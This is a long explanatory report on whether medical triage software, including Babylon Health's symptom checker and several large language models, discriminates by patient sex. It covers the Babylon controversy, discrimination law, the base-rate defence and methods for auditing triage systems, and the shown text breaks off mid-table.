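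This explains the list of conditions better than it explains the advice. In a 60-year-old woman, panic attacks may well cause such symptoms more often than heart attacks do. But Razzaki and colleagues had designed the advice to weigh harm as well as likelihood, and triage is meant to catch the worst case even when it is unlikely. The American and Australasian scales put chest pain like hers at level 2 for either sex. Comparing her with a younger man doesn't help much either, because a 44-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea also needs an urgent ECG. By that standard, the advice to the woman was wrong whatever the software advised the man.

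The defence also depends on the quality of the data. If doctors miss more heart attacks in women, the studies behind Babylon's base rates will understate women's risk, and the program will reproduce the error even if its calculations are correct. This is label bias, an error in the records a system learns from. Babylon did not publish the heart attack figures it used, so outsiders could not check how much this affected the program's results.

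A different case shows the risk of relying on general probabilities. Dr Murphy entered the details of a fictional woman with a new breast lump, and the chatbot rated osteoporosis, a bone disease, as a "moderately likely" cause. A Babylon spokesperson said osteoporosis was statistically the medical issue most likely to need attention. That may be true of women her age, but she was asking about a breast lump. Babylon said it would look into whether the checker should address the user's main complaint first.

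### The men it missed

Babylon's symptom checker missed likely heart attacks in men as well as women, although the case is usually described as one in which it flagged a man's heart attack but not a woman's.

In 2018, the Financial Times entered the details of a 66-year-old obese male smoker with sudden chest pain and heavy sweating into Babylon's symptom checker. According to Medical Brief's *High-profile health app under scrutiny after 'serious failures' complaints*, the checker gave a panic attack as the probable cause for nine out of ten people with similar symptoms and did not mention a heart attack. On its chest pain web page, the NHS advised people with such symptoms to call an ambulance. Babylon replied that results could vary if the user selected a different symptom.

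On 24 February 2020, Dr Murphy revealed himself at a Royal Society of Medicine debate as David Watkins, a consultant oncologist at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital. He presented a test in which he posed as a 67-year-old white man who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had central chest pain at rest. The chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, and did not warn of a heart problem, as the BMJ reported in *Row over Babylon's chatbot shows lack of regulation* (2020). In a demonstration on the BBC programme Newsnight the same week, the chatbot suggested that an older male smoker with chest pain had gastritis or a sickle cell crisis, a complication of an inherited blood disorder, and advised him to see a GP within six hours. Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11* reports that the cardiologist Amitava Banerjee said on the programme that a heart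 attack was far more likely.

The probability defence cannot explain these results. Older male smokers have a high base rate of heart attacks, so they should have been the easiest patients for a program that used base rates well. Babylon's estimates of how symptoms relate to diseases, its harm values or its red-flag rules must also have been poor, at least for some combinations of symptoms. Babylon changed the product over time, so the newspaper in 2018 and Watkins in 2019 may have tested different versions.

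None of this rules out that the software treated women worse. A program can miss heart attacks in both sexes and still miss more of them in women, and there are too few published cases to tell whether Babylon's did.

### What one matched pair can prove

Watkins had run what auditors call a swap test, giving the system the same case twice and changing only the patient's sex. If his other answers and the program version were the same both times, the entry for sex changed the advice in that case. This is direct evidence and needs no statistics, because the same program can be tested on both versions of the patient. Researchers running vignette experiments had to compare groups of clinicians.

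Keeping the two cases identical is harder with a chatbot than with a written vignette. Babylon's program selected its follow-up questions by calculation, so it could have asked the man something it never asked the woman. The difference would still come from the patient's sex, but through the questions rather than directly through the estimate of risk.

A single pair also doesn't show how often the advice changes, whether women usually come off worse when it does, or how large the difference in the underlying probabilities is. With the invented harm values above, probabilities of 5.2% and 5.4% would send two patients to different places, just as 1% and 30% would. Watkins was also looking for failures and chose which results to publish. Estimating how the software treated women in general would require many pairs, chosen before anyone saw the results, and doctors' judgement of the right advice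 for each. Even then, the pairs alone could not settle whether a difference with a statistical basis amounts to discrimination.

Babylon's own published test also can't show whether the software treated women and men differently, because the paper gives no results by the patient's sex and includes no pairs of cases that differ only in sex. Razzaki and colleagues had GPs act out 100 written cases in consultations with the software and with seven other doctors, and an independent judge set a range of acceptable advice for each case. The software's advice was at least as urgent as the judge's minimum in 97.0% of cases, compared with an average of 93.1% for the doctors. When three of Babylon's in-house GPs set the ranges instead, the software's scores fell to between 81% and 90%, still slightly above the doctors' average on the same ranges.

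Outside researchers Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong doubted even the general result. They argued in The Lancet in 2018 that the study was not convincing evidence that the checker could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the checker might do significantly worse. Zawati and Lang cite a later comparison in which Babylon suggested the right condition about 32% of the time, compared with just over 70% for Ada and 82% for GPs.

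### The dispute with Watkins

Watkins had been raising concerns since 2017. He told Pulse (*Babylon launches 'troll' attack on doctor who tested AI app*) that he asked to meet the company and the regulators in May 2018, when he thought the flaws had become dangerous, and that nobody acknowledged the request. Babylon said it had repeatedly invited him to meet its doctors and test its software, and that he had refused.

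When he went public, Babylon called him a "troll" in a statement. It accused him of running about 2,400 tests and posting over 6,000 "misleading attacks", and said he had considered the results of fewer than 100 tests concerning. A panel of senior clinicians had reviewed these and found 20 "genuine errors", which the company said it had fixed. Babylon did not confirm which errors they were, MedCity News reported.

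Watkins disputed the total of 2,400 tests. He had probably completed 800 or 900 full runs, many of them repeats, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot startup Babylon Health attacks physician for '2,400 Twitter troll tests'*. Twenty errors are 0.8% of 2,400 tests but more than 2% of 900. Neither percentage is an error rate for patients, because Watkins picked the cases, concentrating on warning signs and common complaints, and Babylon decided what counted as an error. Without the list of 20 errors, outsiders could not know whether it included the case of the woman with chest pain.

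Babylon's best argument was that its software had been used millions of times without a single report of harm. But someone who has an unrecognised heart attack after the software reassures them has no reason to report it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, stated in *Freedom of Information request on records of correspondence from doctors* (2021) that medical staff had sent it very few incident reports about any medical software, and that those generally did not concern symptom checkers.

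### The regulator's letter

Watkins met the MHRA in October 2020. Two of its senior officials, Duncan McPherson and Johan Ordish, replied in a letter dated 4 December that his "concerns are all valid and ones that we share". The letter became public the following March, and Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals 'concerns' over Babylon's 'chatbot'* (2021) summarises the first report of it.

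According to MedCity News, Watkins had raised concerns about the chatbot's safety, the company's advertising claims and a data breach in which one user could see other patients' video consultations. In their letter, the officials endorsed all of his concerns together, but they made no finding of sex bias, and the reported passages do not mention women. Babylon responded that the MHRA had made no public statement about the safety of its product and had imposed no penalty.

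The officials also admitted that the agency had limited powers. McPherson wrote that several of the issues "fall outside of our existing remit" (Lintern, 2021, *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*). Under the rules at the time, Babylon's chatbot was a class I, or low-risk, device. The company had to register it with the MHRA, but it did not need approval before patients used it. European rules due in May 2020 would have moved many such apps into class IIa or higher, and Babylon had said it would be ready. The UK left the European Union, and the stricter classification did not take effect there.

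Responsibility was also divided among four bodies. The MHRA oversaw device safety, the Care Quality Commission inspected the health services that used the devices, and two others dealt with research and value for money. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the BMJ that this made it hard to know who was accountable. Watkins had complained to both the MHRA and the Care Quality Commission, but neither took regulatory action.

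### The company's collapse

Babylon failed for financial reasons. It listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion, and its share price then fell by more than 99%. In August 2022, it withdrew Ask A&E, the version of the symptom checker it had supplied to NHS hospitals, because the contracts were no longer profitable, according to NHS For Sale's *Babylon Health*. Babylon lost $221 million that year.

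A plan to take Babylon private fell through in August 2023, and two of its American subsidiaries filed for liquidation on 9 August (Fierce Healthcare, *Once a 'unicorn,' Babylon Health sells UK business to eMed*). On 30 August, administrators took over the British holding company and Babylon Partners, the division that held the symptom checker and triage tools (Nicol-Schwarz, 2023, *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business*). They sold much of the British business to the American company eMed, and shareholders received nothing. The online practice continued as eMed GP at Hand.

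## When a difference in triage counts as discrimination

Babylon defended its symptom checker by pointing out that it worked on probability. Any developer whose program uses a patient's sex can make the same defence, and the statistics behind it are often right. Whether the defence succeeds depends on what counts as discrimination and how likely an illness has to be before a patient needs urgent care.

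### Disparity, bias and two kinds of discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause. In Western Australia, Stewart and colleagues studied chest pain patients who went on to have a heart event or die within 30 days. Among those who had a troponin test, women waited an average of 50.7 minutes for the first one and men waited 45.3. These averages alone do not show why women waited longer. The women in this group were older, and fewer of them had the top triage level.

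*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes bias as giving two patients with the same symptoms, vital signs, history and signs of urgency different triage scores solely because of a non-clinical attribute such as gender. In Coisy and colleagues' experiment, French emergency staff rated men as more urgent than women after reading the same text, which seems to fit this description. But this definition treats sex as non-clinical, which people who defend using base rates in triage dispute, since sex affects how likely a heart attack is and how doctors should read an ECG.

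The European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), which bans sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of sex. A program that moved every woman with chest pain from level 2 to the less urgent level 3 would discriminate directly, because the standard triage scales put cardiac-sounding chest pain at level 2 for both sexes.

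However, a rule that uses a patient's sex is not necessarily discriminatory. According to the directive's preamble, men and women are not in comparable situations when differences in their health care result from physical differences between them. The lower ECG threshold for women is a clear example.

Other rules are harder to classify. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, a study of decision aids for family doctors, describes one from the late 1990s that counted male sex as a high-risk feature. A woman with the same symptoms, medical history and ECG as a man would therefore have appeared to be at lower risk. The rule reflects a difference in how often men and women have heart disease, and it is debatable whether such a difference makes two patients' situations not comparable.

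An apparently neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Suppose a hospital fast-tracks only patients who report chest pain. *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology*, a medical review, cites a meta-analysis in which 88.3% of younger women with heart attacks had chest pain, compared with 92.4% of younger men. Per 1,000 heart attacks in each group, the rule would miss 117 women and 76 men. The aim is legitimate, since a department cannot fast-track everyone. But if adding breathlessness and jaw pain to the rule would catch most of the missed patients without overwhelming the staff, the narrower rule is hard to justify as necessary.

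This general justification applies only to indirect discrimination. For direct discrimination, the directive has a much narrower exception, for services meant wholly or mainly for one sex. Neither definition mentions motive, so a hospital could discriminate through software without anyone there intending to.

### The base-rate defence

Suppose a man and a woman, both 55, report the same chest pain to a triage program. It estimates a 10% chance of a heart attack for him and 5% for her, sends him to the emergency department, and tells her to see her family doctor. These numbers are invented, but the ratio is close to the one in the Western Australian records. The developer could defend the difference in three steps:

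1. Heart attacks are rarer in women of this age than in men.
2. The same symptoms therefore mean a lower probability of a heart attack in a woman.
3. A lower probability warrants less urgency.

Economists call this kind of reasoning statistical discrimination. Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain how unprejudiced employers could still treat groups unequally by judging applicants on their group's average.

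Accurate statistics do not always make it legal to treat men and women differently. The 2004 directive recognises that some risks vary between the sexes, but it generally bars insurers from basing premiums on sex. It originally let countries make exceptions where the data were reliable, but those exceptions no longer apply. Health care is different because a patient's sex can affect which treatment will help. A statistical defence of a difference in triage therefore has to be judged on whether the difference leads to the right care.

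### Are heart attacks rarer in women?

The recorded rates are consistently lower in women. In the Western Australian and American studies of chest pain patients, women were about half as likely as men to have a serious outcome within 30 days. *The Diagnostic Value of Clinical Symptoms in Women and Men* (Van der Meer, Backus and colleagues, 2015) followed 2,331 chest pain patients without a STEMI at ten Dutch hospitals. Within six weeks, doctors had confirmed coronary artery disease in 11% of the women and 21% of the men, although the women were three years older on average.

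Differences in risk factors explain only part of the gap. In the American cohort that ReachMD describes, women's odds of dying or having a heart attack within 30 days were about 55% lower than men's, and still 35% lower after researchers adjusted for heart disease risk factors and the first troponin result.

However, hospital records contain only the heart attacks that doctors found. Suppose that 8 of every 100 women with the 55-year-old's symptoms are having a heart attack, and that doctors never diagnose 3 of them. The records contain only the other 5, so a program that learns from them will estimate the woman's risk at 5% instead of 8%. This is label bias, and checking the program against the same records won't reveal it, because 5 in 100 of the women it scores at 5% will have a recorded heart attack. The error can also grow if the low score means that fewer women are tested, because doctors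 will then diagnose fewer of their heart attacks and the next version of the program will learn an even lower rate.

*High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the effect could be. The study followed 1,126 patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome at an Edinburgh hospital in 2012. Doctors used the standard troponin test, with a cutoff of 50 nanograms per litre for everyone. The researchers also ran a more sensitive test, without showing doctors the results, and used cutoffs of 16 for women and 34 for men, the levels that about 1% of healthy women and men exceed.

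By the standard test, 11% of the women and 19% of the men had had a heart attack. By the sensitive test, the figures were 22% and 21%, so the gap between men and women disappeared. The sensitive test identified another 56 women and 14 men. Only one of those 56 women had angiography, compared with 26 of the 55 women whom the standard test had identified. Within a year, 25% of the 56 had died or had another heart attack. The rate was 24% among women identified by the standard test and 4% among women without a heart attack, which suggests that most of the extra diagnoses were real.

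The single cutoff of 50 is also a plausible example of indirect discrimination. It was the same for both sexes, but it missed about half of heart attacks in women and about a tenth of those in men, as judged by the sensitive test. Removing this disadvantage to women meant treating men and women differently.

Later evidence makes the Edinburgh result look less dramatic. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports a randomised trial of the same cutoffs in 48,282 patients at ten hospitals. The number of women identified as having damaged heart muscle rose by 42%, and the number of men by 6%. But these women remained less likely than men to have a blocked artery opened (15% against 34%), and their rate of further heart attacks or cardiovascular death within a year barely fell, from 18% to 17%. *Sex‐specific high‐sensitivity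 troponin T cut‐points have similar safety but lower efficacy* (Montgomery, Ashburn and Snavely, 2025) found no safety advantage in separate cutoffs for a different troponin test in an American cohort.

The Edinburgh women were also six years older than the men on average, and doctors already suspected a heart problem in all the patients. The result therefore does not show that men and women of the same age with chest pain have equal risk. *Sex-Based Differences in the Presentation of Myocardial Infarction*, a case report, cites a study of 563 people in which about 30% of women's heart attacks went undiagnosed, compared with 16% of men's. If the same shares were missed in the Western Australian figures, the true rates would be roughly 6.4% for women and 11% for men, instead of 4.5% and 9.2%. This correction is crude, because the recorded figures include deaths and the two populations differ,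 but it suggests that label bias accounts for some of the gap and not all of it.

### Do the same symptoms mean a lower probability?

A lower base rate of heart attacks leads to a lower probability given the symptoms only if those symptoms are about equally strong evidence in men and women. Overall, they seem to be. Van der Meer and colleagues tested how well a standard list of 12 symptoms separated patients with coronary disease from those without it. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 for women and 0.71 for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

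Individual symptoms differed more between the sexes. In women, sweating raised the odds of coronary disease by about 70% and nausea or vomiting raised them by about 50%, although the estimate for nausea was compatible with no effect. In men, neither symptom predicted the disease. If the two symptoms occur independently, these figures and the overall rates give a woman with both a probability of roughly 19%, while a man with both would stay at about 21%. The twofold gap between the sexes would almost vanish for these patients, so a program that gave nausea the same weight for everyone would underestimate the women's risk.

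The gap between men's and women's risk also depends on which other facts the program has about the patient. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* (Kline, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes a program that took eight facts about a patient, including age, sex and race, and looked up what had happened to earlier patients with the same profile. Its database covered 14,796 people seen in emergency departments for possible acute coronary syndrome. One common profile was a white or Asian patient over 50 with no sweating, no history of coronary disease, no chest tenderness and neither of two warning signs on the ECG. The probability of acute coronary syndrome was 12% for a man with this profile and 6% for a woman. For the same profile at ages 39 to 50, it was 4% and 1%. Among patients of that age who were neither white nor Asian, it was 1% for both sexes. Women had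 half the risk of men in only the first of these three groups.

### Does a lower probability mean less urgency?

A lower probability justifies less urgent advice only when it falls below the point at which urgent care becomes worthwhile. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the standard way to find that point, which *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains. The doctor chooses the action with the lowest expected harm, as Babylon's program was designed to do.

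In triage, the two possible mistakes are a needless visit and a missed heart attack. Let *p* be the probability of a heart attack, and count a needless visit as 1 unit of harm and a miss as *r* units. Sending the patient to the emergency department has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, the chance that the visit is needless. Keeping the patient at home has an expected harm of *r* × *p*. Sending the patient is better when *r* × *p* is larger than 1 − *p*, or *p* is above 1/(1 + *r*). *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the same formula for treatment decisions, with the ratio of benefit to harm in place of *r*.

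If missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, patients should go to the emergency department when their chance of a heart attack is above 1/51, or about 2%. The man at 10% and the woman at 5% are both well above that cutoff, so both should go, even though her risk is half his. Sending 100 women like her would cause 95 needless visits, or 95 units of harm. Keeping them at home would miss 5 heart attacks, or 250 units.

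The two patients should get different advice only if the cutoff falls between 5% and 10%, and a cutoff in that range is right only if missing a heart attack is between 9 and 19 times as bad as a needless visit. A developer who relies on the base-rate defence would therefore have to defend that judgment too.

Doctors disagree about how many unnecessary referrals to accept. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) surveyed 313 Dutch family doctors about patients without typical symptoms. Three-quarters would accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each case of acute coronary syndrome, which matches the 50 to 1 in the example. But the most common answer, from 26%, was 10 to 25 referrals, and another 21% chose 5 to 10. A doctor who did not refer patients whose chance of being ill was below 1 in 11 would refer the man at 10% and not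 the woman at 5%. The survey asked about the ratio across all referrals, so the answers do not translate exactly into a cutoff for an individual patient. Most of the doctors also wanted to miss no more than 1% of cases, which Harskamp and colleagues noted would require referring virtually everyone.

Kline and colleagues used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a cutoff of 2.0% for formal heart testing. At that cutoff, the base-rate defence sometimes works. Among white or Asian patients aged 39 to 50 with the low-risk profile, the man's 4% is above the cutoff and the woman's 1% is below it, which supports further tests for him but not for her. However, both patients had already seen a doctor and had an ECG, so the calculation would not justify telling the woman to stay at home before anyone had examined her.

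This also matters for the legal test of a comparable situation. If triage is about whether a patient needs urgent care, a man at 10% and a woman at 5% are in comparable situations because both need it. Patients at 4% and 1% may not be in comparable situations.

### A diagnosis that really is more common in women

The heart attack example makes the defence look weaker than it sometimes is, because Babylon's program also gave poor advice to men. A harder case arises when the software uses a well-established fact about women. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, found such a case by giving three language models the same description of a two-week headache that painkillers did not relieve, with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the last sentence varied. In six versions it described the patient as a man or a woman aged 25,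 38 or 65, and in a seventh it gave the age as 38 without stating the sex.

Each model received each version 30 times, for 630 runs. It had to return a diagnosis, a severity score from 1 to 10, an urgency level, and one of three actions: emergency room, doctor's appointment or self-care. The table shows how often each model chose the emergency room.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
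|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

At age 25, all three models sent men to the emergency room much more often than women. At 38, the gap was statistically significant only for Gemini, and at 65 it had disappeared in every model. The abstract reports all three *p*-values at age 25 as below 0.001, but the results table lists 0.011 for Gemini, which is still below the stricter threshold of 0.0167 that Wong set to allow for multiple comparisons.

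The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which can be caused by a brain tumour or by idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), in which the pressure rises without an identifiable cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age. Wong argues that the models attributed young women's symptoms to IIH and treated it as an outpatient problem, but sent more of the men to the emergency room because they also treated a tumour as possible. Wong calls this diagnostic substitution. The gap disappears at 65, when IIH is rare, which fits that explanation better than a general tendency to take women less seriously.

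The results support the explanation only partly. GPT mentioned a tumour or other mass in a third of its answers about 25-year-old men and in none about women of that age, which fits the explanation. But Gemini mentioned a mass for 87% of the 25-year-old women and sent none of them to the emergency room. Claude named IIH for every 25-year-old, male or female, and it sent every 38-year-old woman to the emergency room although it named IIH for 87% of them. The diagnosis probably contributed to the gap, but other influences must have too. A direct test would be to ask the models for the urgency level alone, or to give them the same diagnosis for both sexes.

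Even if Wong's explanation is right, the models' advice does not follow from the base rate. Suppose that, among young people with these symptoms, 2 men and 2 women have a tumour, 1 man and 8 women have IIH, and 10 of each have something harmless. A tumour is then less likely in a woman (2 in 20, or 10%) than in a man (2 in 13, or 15%), but a woman is more likely to have one of the two serious conditions (50%, compared with 23% for a man). IIH can permanently destroy sight, and Wong argues that it needs urgent assessment just as a tumour does. If so, the higher rate of IIH makes the woman's case more urgent.

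Wong's experiment used one set of symptoms, which were neurological, so the results do not show that the models would treat chest pain the same way. Thirty runs of one description measure how consistently a model responds to that text, so a small *p*-value does not show that the gap would appear across many different patients. The models also could not ask follow-up questions, and all three were the cheaper versions that companies are likely to build into products.

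Wong did not compare the answers with those of doctors, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice to men or to women was closer to correct. Many answers that recommended a doctor's appointment for women also called for urgent or prompt assessment, so the percentages overstate the practical difference. The argument that the women were undertriaged relies on medical knowledge about raised pressure in the skull.

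### The harm of ignoring base rates

People who defend using base rates can accept all of this and still object that ignoring base rates also harms patients. Suppose that, for some mild set of symptoms, 3% of men and 0.6% of women are having a heart attack, and the program sees equal numbers of each. If it ignores sex, it gives everyone a risk of 1.8%, just below the 2% cutoff, and sends nobody to hospital. Three in every 100 men stay at home with a heart attack that a program taking sex into account would have caught.

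Ignoring sex can also harm women. If the risk of a heart attack is 4% for men and 1% for women, the pooled estimate is 2.5%, and the program sends everyone for a visit. For every 100 women, this causes 99 needless visits to find one heart attack. If missing a heart attack does 50 times as much harm as a needless visit, the program does 99 units of harm to avoid 50.

Needless visits can harm patients. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* reports that fewer than 10% of emergency patients with acute chest pain have acute coronary syndrome, and that excessive testing exposes patients to invasive procedures that can injure them. In Western Australia, only 0.4% of the patients whom emergency departments sent home had acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days. Stewart and colleagues warned that trying to lower this rate further could do more harm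 through unnecessary testing. Women already face a higher risk of complications than men from artery-opening procedures, so over-testing could harm them more.

Base rates can also help doctors notice an illness they would otherwise overlook. Wong accepts that doctors should consider IIH in young women with these symptoms, and a program that left it out might delay the treatment that saves their sight.

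These are good reasons to let a program use base rates when the probabilities for men and women fall close to a well-chosen cutoff. They do not justify sending home a 55-year-old woman with a 5% risk, which is more than twice the 2% cutoff. They also give the developer a reason to correct the records, since using a wrong base rate causes the same harm as ignoring a right one. In the label bias example, the true rate was 1.6 times the recorded one. If that ratio held at lower risks, women with a recorded risk between 1.25% and 2% would actually be above the cutoff, and the program would wrongly keep all of them at home.

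## How to test a triage system for discrimination

Auditors have three main ways to check whether a triage system discriminates by sex. In a swap test, they enter the same patient as a man and as a woman and compare the urgency levels. To compare miss rates, they calculate the share of ill men and of ill women whom the system rated as low risk. To check calibration, they see whether men and women with the same risk score turn out to be ill equally often. A system can pass one test and fail another, and when an illness is rarer in one sex, some of the tests conflict.

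### The swap test

Young and Matthews made about 9,300 swap-test pairs from the Boston emergency records and calculated two figures:

- Flip rate = pairs in which the two versions get different urgency levels ÷ all pairs
- Undertriage ratio = pairs in which the woman gets the less urgent level ÷ pairs in which the man does

In this ratio, a patient counts as undertriaged if the system rates the other version of the same case as more urgent, even if the patient's own level was right for the illness.

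Auditors need both the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the system changes its answer, and the ratio of flips against the woman to flips against the man. If a system changes its answer in 120 of 1,000 pairs and gives the less urgent level to the woman in 80 of them and to the man in 40, its flip rate is 12% and its ratio is 2. A system that splits its 120 flips evenly has the same flip rate but a ratio of 1. Its advice depends on the patient's sex or is erratic, but women don't get the less urgent level more often than men. A system with only three flips, two against the woman and one against the man, also has a ratio of 2, but it almost always treats the two versions alike.

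Auditors also need to check whether an uneven split could be due to chance. McNemar's test treats each flip as a coin toss, because a system with no preference is equally likely to flip either way. A split at least as uneven as 80 to 40 would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 audits.

A swap test requires cases and access to the system, but no information about who turned out to be ill, so outsiders can run one, as Watkins did with Babylon's symptom checker. The test also deals with the objection that men with chest pain are sicker on average, since both versions of the patient have the same symptoms. However, the patient's sex may already have shaped the notes. If a nurse wrote "anxious" because the patient was a woman, the male version will include that word too. The system may then rate both versions as less urgent, and the swap test won't detect the bias.

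### Telling bias from noise

A fixed question tree always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they can give the same patient different urgency levels on two runs. Part of the flip rate then comes from this randomness, not from the patient's sex, and auditors have to measure that part by running identical cases repeatedly.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this baseline, the rate at which a model's decisions differ between identical runs, for six language models on 16 invented cases. Most models ran each case ten times. Decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs of the main model, and the rate across all six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If changing the patient's gender changed 12% of decisions, that would be a warning sign in the steadiest model but ordinary noise in the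 least steady. The baseline also depends on the decision. In the main model it was 2.2% for transfer to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs, so an audit of triage needs a baseline for the urgency level.

Even with a baseline, the flip rate is poor at detecting small biases. Suppose a system rates the male version of a borderline case as urgent in 50% of runs and the female version in 40%. Two runs of the male version differ 50% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) and two runs of the female version differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), so the baseline averages 49%. A run of the male version and a run of the female version differ 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), which is only one point above the baseline despite the ten-point gap in urgent ratings.

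Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for any yes-or-no decision, the expected flip rate equals the average baseline plus the square of the difference in probability. Here that square is 0.1², or 0.01. An auditor who reran only the male version would have found a baseline of 50% and no excess.

A flip rate no higher than the baseline is not evidence of fairness. The direction of the flips is much more informative. For example, if only the man got the urgent rating in about 300 of 1,000 pairs and only the woman did in about 200, the ratio would be 1.5.

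Developers can remove most of the randomness by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. This eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. A model they reached through a company's servers still gave different decisions in 2.3% of comparisons. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) also found that accuracy varied across 20 identical runs of a mathematics test at temperature zero. Young and Matthews used this setting to rerun 499 cases on one model, although through a different provider from the one in their main audit. The triage level changed in two cases, giving a baseline of 0.4%.

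If a hospital runs the model with randomness on, an audit at temperature zero tests a different system. For example, a patient's chance of an urgent rating might fall from 52% to 48% when the auditor changes the recorded sex. The rating would then flip every time at temperature zero, but in the hospital it would flip barely more often than it does between two runs on the unchanged record.

Language models react to harmless changes in wording, so a model's answer may change after a sex swap for reasons other than sex, even if it stays the same when identical text is rerun. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam cases, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence instead, without changing its meaning, the answer changed in 14.1%. The difference could easily be due to chance.

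In a separate experiment on 100 patient descriptions, Yang and colleagues changed either the patient's sex or the style of writing. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the results changed more than they did when the same text was rerun, but 12 of those 14 no longer stood out when compared with the effect of rewording the text. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing against a rewording that alters about as much text as the swap does, since longer edits change more of the system's decisions.

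Comparing the effect of a gender swap with the effect of rewording can be too strict a test. Rewording may slightly change the clinical meaning, so a swap that changes results no more than rewording does could still have a real effect. Flip rates also miss shifts that are too small to change the final answer. When Yang and colleagues turned men into women in short professional biographies, the odds that a model chose "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 40%, but the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the rewording baseline because the model was already confident about most biographies. Auditors who can see a triage system's underlying risk scores should compare those as well as the triage levels.

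### What to swap, and when not to

A medical record can reveal a patient's sex through a form field, a name, pronouns and titles. If an auditor changes the sex field but leaves "she" in the notes, the record contradicts itself, and the system may react to the contradiction. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), a test of bias in medical question answering, uses a language model to rewrite the cases, with instructions to change every pronoun and title but no medical fact.

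Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) point out in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* that names are harder to swap cleanly because they also suggest age and race. Young and Matthews therefore chose each replacement name from the same racial group. They also swapped the name and the sex entry separately in two models that tended to undertriage women. In one model, changing the sex entry alone produced the tendency, and in the other it appeared only when both changed.

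An audit's conclusion can depend on how the test signals a patient's gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on how the prompt signalled the group. A system that ignores the sex field may still respond to a name, so finding no bias with one signal does not rule out bias with another.

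Auditors should also swap gender in both directions. Guerra-Adames and colleagues, in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a language model to imitate triage nurses at a Bordeaux hospital. Changing only the gendered wording in the notes made the predicted triage levels more urgent on balance, whether men became women or women became men. Changing only the sex field made them less urgent, again in both directions. An auditor who only turned men into women would have concluded from the edited notes that the model favoured women, and from the edited sex field that it disadvantaged them.

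Some cases have no sensible counterpart in the other sex, such as pregnancy or diseases of the ovaries, testicles and prostate. Young and Matthews excluded 4,577 pregnancy-related visits and left another 22 sex-linked cases unswapped. The Bordeaux researchers searched the notes for word fragments such as "uter" and "prostat" and removed the matching records. A swap test therefore can't measure how well a system handles these conditions.

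In other cases the auditor can swap the patient's gender, but the right answer may change with it. Lower belly pain in a 25-year-old woman could be an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb, but the same pain in a man could not. *Towards clinical AI fairness* (2023) notes that this kind of test assumes the prediction should stay the same, which is not always plausible in medicine. A changed prediction is a reason to look for a medical justification. Bellibatlu and colleagues listed in advance which differences between groups clinicians could defend, so the results could not influence the list.

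### Miss rates and calibration

The other two tests compare real patients, so they require a record of who was ill. In the formulas below, P(A | B) means the share of patients with B who also have A, and the low band is the patients the system rates as less urgent.

- Equal miss rates: P(low band | ill, woman) = P(low band | ill, man)
- Calibration: P(ill | score *s*, woman) = P(ill | score *s*, man) = *s*

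*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker definition of calibration, which requires only that the same share of each group has the outcome at a given score. This definition also works for triage levels, which have no percentage attached. Young and Matthews compared the shares of women and men admitted to hospital at each urgency level and reported the largest difference as the calibration gap.

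The two tests can give different results. In an invented example, a system sorts 1,000 men and 1,000 women with chest pain into a high band and a low band.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients having a heart attack | 100 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
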